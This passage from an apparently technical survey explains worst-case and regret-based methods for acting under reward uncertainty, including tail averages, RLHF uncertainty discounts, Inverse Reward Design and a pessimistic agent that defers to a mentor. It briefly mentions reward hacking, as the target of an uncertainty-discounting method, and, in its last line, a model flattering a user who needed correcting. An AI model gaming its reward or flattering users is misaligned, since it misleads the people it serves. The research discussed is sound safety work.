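Averaging a policy's value over the worst 5% of rewards is still a worst case, but over a smaller set of priors. This average equals the lowest expected value an adversary can produce by multiplying each reward's probability by at most 20, the same kind of cap that a quantilizer places on actions. Unlike the minimum, it does not depend on how many rewards the designer samples. If a policy's value is normally distributed under the designer's belief about the reward, the average is 2.06 standard deviations below the mean. The lowest of 100 samples is typically about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean and the lowest of 10,000 about 3.9, so a designer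 who uses the minimum becomes more cautious by running the sampler for longer.

For normally distributed reward weights, the tail average equals the closed-form worst case over the ellipsoid with a radius of 2.06, instead of the 65 needed for 95% confidence with 4,096 features. The smaller radius is safe only if the prior is right. If it is, the belief stays accurate whichever policy training selects.

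When the states and actions are few enough to list, Brown and colleagues solved the problem as a linear programme over visit frequencies. This took a few hundred seconds on a laptop for problems with thousands of states. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to tasks with continuous states and actions.

In one test, a factory could either replace a machine's parts or do nothing. Doing nothing was cheap on average, but its cost had a longer tail as the machine aged. The policy with the best mean never replaced the parts. The policy with the best average over the worst 1% always replaced them in the last of four stages of ageing and sometimes in the two before. Intermediate values of λ greatly improved the tail and made the average only slightly worse.

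In another test, a demonstrator crossed a grid on white cells only, which left it unclear how bad the red cells were. Brown and colleagues' policies had better averages and better tails than both a maximin method and one that ignored risk. But they measured this over the same 2,000 sampled rewards that their method had optimised, so the result shows that the optimiser works but doesn't show that the belief about the rewards was accurate.

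The designer still has to choose λ and the size of the tail. Brown and colleagues would have a car respond more cautiously to an unfamiliar object on the road than a vacuum cleaner responds to an unfamiliar floor pattern. *CurveRL* (2026) deals with randomness in a model's responses rather than uncertain rewards, but it also concludes that the best measure of risk depends on the designer's attitude to risk.

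### Discounts for uncertainty

A discount lowers the reward of each response according to how uncertain it is. The formula in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* covers several common discounts. An adversary may replace the designer's belief p about a response's reward r with another distribution Q, at a price of β × KL(Q, p). The lowest total of average reward plus price is

−β log E_p [ exp(−r/β) ].

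This follows from the Donsker-Varadhan formula, applied here to the possible rewards of one response instead of the responses to one prompt. The adversary does best by multiplying the probability of each possible reward r by exp(−r/β), then rescaling so the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response at 2 and the other two score it at −1. The mean is 1.4, the variance 1.44 and the minimum −1.

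| β | Effective reward | Mean minus variance/(2β) | Adversary's weight on the two low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.33 | 25% |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 83% |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −5.80 | almost 100% |

As β grows, the effective reward approaches the mean, and as β shrinks, it approaches the minimum. The variance penalty is exact for a normal distribution and a good approximation for others when β is large. In this example the penalty is too small at β = 1 and far too large at β = 0.1, where it puts the estimated effective reward well below the lowest score from any model.

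The paper recommends the variance penalty by default and, for simplicity, sets β equal to the weight of the policy's KL penalty, though it notes that the two need not match. This default is worst when that weight is 0.1 and the models differ by several points. Variance estimates from an ensemble of five also have a relative error of about 71%. The paper contains derivations but no training runs, so it does not show which discount produces better policies.

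The same paper derives an optimistic formula, β log E[exp(r/β)], by treating exp(r/β) as the probability that a response is optimal. In the example with β = 1, this formula raises the reward to 1.79. The averaging argument still holds, because a designer who maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty would still use 1.4. The higher value comes from the assumed probability model.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) gives a reward less influence when an agent's value networks disagree or when annotators' scores vary. In simple grid worlds with simulated annotators, this cut reward hacking incidents by up to 93.6%. The method relies on measured uncertainty to bound the reward's likely error, and that bound fails when a whole ensemble shares an error, as with the overrated lists described earlier.

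### A stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* applies worst-case planning to a reward that a designer wrote by hand. Its central assumption is that designers choose a reward because it produces good behaviour in the environments they have in mind. The stated reward is therefore evidence about the intended one only for situations that occur in those environments.

Let F(s) be the average features of the robot's behaviour when it optimises a stated reward s in the training environment. If the intended weights are θ, the chance that the designer writes s is

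exp(k θ · F(s)) / Σ exp(k θ · F(s′)),

where the sum covers every reward s′ that the designer could have written and k measures how reliably the designer chooses well. Multiplying this by the prior for θ and rescaling gives the posterior.

For example, suppose the training map has a ten-step route with four steps on grass and a 14-step dirt path, and each step costs 1 point. The designer writes a reward that makes the robot take the dirt path. If grass really costs an extra 2 points per step, the dirt path is better by 4 points. If grass costs only an extra 0.5, the dirt path is worse by 2. With k at 0.5, the designer writes this reward 88% of the time in the first case and 27% in the second. If the two grass costs were equally likely beforehand, the higher cost now has a probability of 77%.

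Neither route crosses lava, so the intended weight on lava doesn't affect the numerator or denominator of the fraction. The posterior for that weight therefore equals the prior, and the robot doesn't treat lava's absence from the stated reward as evidence that lava is harmless.

The sum is hard to compute because each alternative reward requires solving a planning problem. The paper either samples a few alternatives or treats the stated reward as a set of demonstrations of the behaviour it produces in training. In the worst-case planning that follows, choosing the worst posterior sample separately at each step worked substantially better than choosing one for the whole route, probably because a single sample then has to capture the danger of only one type of terrain rather than all of them.

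The experiments used training maps of 70% dirt and 30% grass and test maps with 5% lava, and counted the runs in which the robot entered lava. There were four versions:

- In the simplest, the robot had a feature for lava, but the designer had never needed to set its weight.
- In another, two sensors agreed throughout training, but in the test one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target.
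- In the other two, the robot saw only 50 noisy measurements of each cell. The designer either fitted the reward directly to these measurements or first trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target.

In the two versions with terrain features, the robot avoided lava reliably, while a robot that took the stated reward literally did much worse. Fitting the reward to the raw measurements gave similar results. Every method did worse with the classifier, partly because the classifier had a good chance of labelling at least one lava cell as the target.

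An averaging robot would handle lava according to its prior. If lava is as likely to be good as bad, its mean weight is zero and the robot drives straight through. If its prior gives an unfamiliar terrain a 1% chance of losing it 100 points per cell and otherwise treats the terrain as harmless, the mean loss is 1 point per cell, and the robot takes a detour if that would lose fewer points. Worst-case planning therefore has some of the same effect as a belief that unfamiliar things are more often disastrous than wonderful. But it produces more caution than that belief would, and according to the paper, a worst-case robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold.

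The method also needs a prior that includes something close to the intended reward, and it assumes that designers don't make systematic mistakes. The paper predicts that follow-up questions to the designer will be key, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) adds them to the method.

### When asking is better than hedging

Suppose a robot reaches unfamiliar terrain that has a 10% chance of being harmful. If the robot crosses, it loses 100 points if the terrain is harmful and none if it is harmless. It loses 3 points for taking a detour and 1 point for asking a question that reveals whether the terrain is harmful.

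| Plan | Terrain harmless | Terrain harmful | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 0 | −100 | −10 | 97 |
| Detour | −3 | −3 | −3 | 3 |
| Ask, then choose | −1 | −4 | −1.3 | 1 |

Asking has the best average and the smallest regret, but the detour has the best worst case. A designer who optimises worst-case value would not give up any points for the answer, since in the worst case the robot loses those points and still has to take the detour. A designer who optimises the average would have the robot ask if asking loses it less than 2.7 points. For a designer who minimises worst-case regret, the limit is 2.91 points, the smallest worst-case regret the robot can achieve without asking, which it does by crossing 3% of the time.

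More generally, no number of answers could add more value than the current policy's largest regret. If getting the answers would use up more value than that, hedging is enough. If it would use up much less, asking is usually better, provided that someone knows the answer and can give it before the policy does something irreversible. As Kassam and Poor advised for filters, the designer still has to hedge against whatever error remains, including mistakes that all raters share.

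### Questions guided by regret

Regan and Boutilier also use regret to choose the questions. Each reward starts with an upper and a lower limit, and the user says whether the reward is above the midpoint between them. Each answer halves the range for that reward. Users who find numbers difficult can instead choose between a certain outcome and a gamble.

The simplest rule is to ask about the widest interval. Regan and Boutilier's rule multiplies each interval's width by how often its situation and action occur under either the current minimax-regret policy or the rival policy that gives it the largest regret. A wide interval doesn't matter if neither policy depends on it.

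They tested this on 20 random problems, each with ten situations and five actions, and therefore 50 unknown rewards. On average, fewer than 100 questions reduced the largest possible regret to zero, which proves that the policy is optimal. Finding a nearly optimal policy took fewer than 50 questions, but proving it was nearly optimal took more. At the end, the intervals still had 67.8% of their original total width. Asking about the widest interval each time reduced the width to 15.6% but lowered regret more slowly.

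In a second test, the task was to allocate computing resources to two servers, with 900 combinations of situation and action. Regret was close to zero after 200 questions, which covered 12% of the combinations. Questions guided by worst-case value covered 68% of them and reduced regret more slowly.

These results depend on users answering every question correctly. If one answer is wrong, the set no longer contains the true reward, and the method can assign zero regret to a bad policy. The method also keeps a separate interval for every situation and action, which is impossible for a language model. The principle of asking only questions whose answers could change the policy still applies, however.

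### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, combine worst-case planning with asking for help. Their idealised agent has a list of world-models, each of which predicts the agent's observations and rewards. The agent updates the models' probabilities as it gathers evidence. It selects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches b, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across them. With b at 0.95, the models it ignores have a combined probability of at most 5%.

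Such an agent rarely tries anything new, so it can hand a decision to a mentor, such as a person. At each step it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. The mentor chooses the action if this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the chance of consulting the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5, the agent ends up choosing the better one more than half the time.

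Their main safety result is about events that have never happened. Take any such event E that is not too hard to compute, and let w be the prior probability of a world-model that matches the true world until E happens and gives zero reward ever after. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time is at most

(1 − b) / w.

The proof works because no observation can distinguish this model from the true world until E happens, so the ratio of their probabilities stays fixed. If b is high enough, the model therefore probably stays on the agent's list. Any action that causes E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either chooses something else or defers to the mentor. The designer does not have to describe E or even think of it.

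However, the agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. If w is one in a million, b must be at least 99.999999% to keep the risk below 1%. Letting the mentor make all the decisions for a long initial period would help, because this raises the probability of the true world and, as long as E does not happen, of its twin.

Like every worst-case guarantee, the theorem requires the true world to be on the list. The list can be very broad, such as all worlds that a computer could simulate within certain limits. But nobody can run the agent with a list that broad, only with very simple ones, and the breadth also means there is no limit on how long the agent takes to match the mentor. The agent is as cautious about unprecedented good events as about unprecedented bad ones, so it may leave the good ones to the mentor. The theorem also doesn't protect against kinds of harm that have already happened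 once, such as flattering a user who needed to hear that they were wrong.
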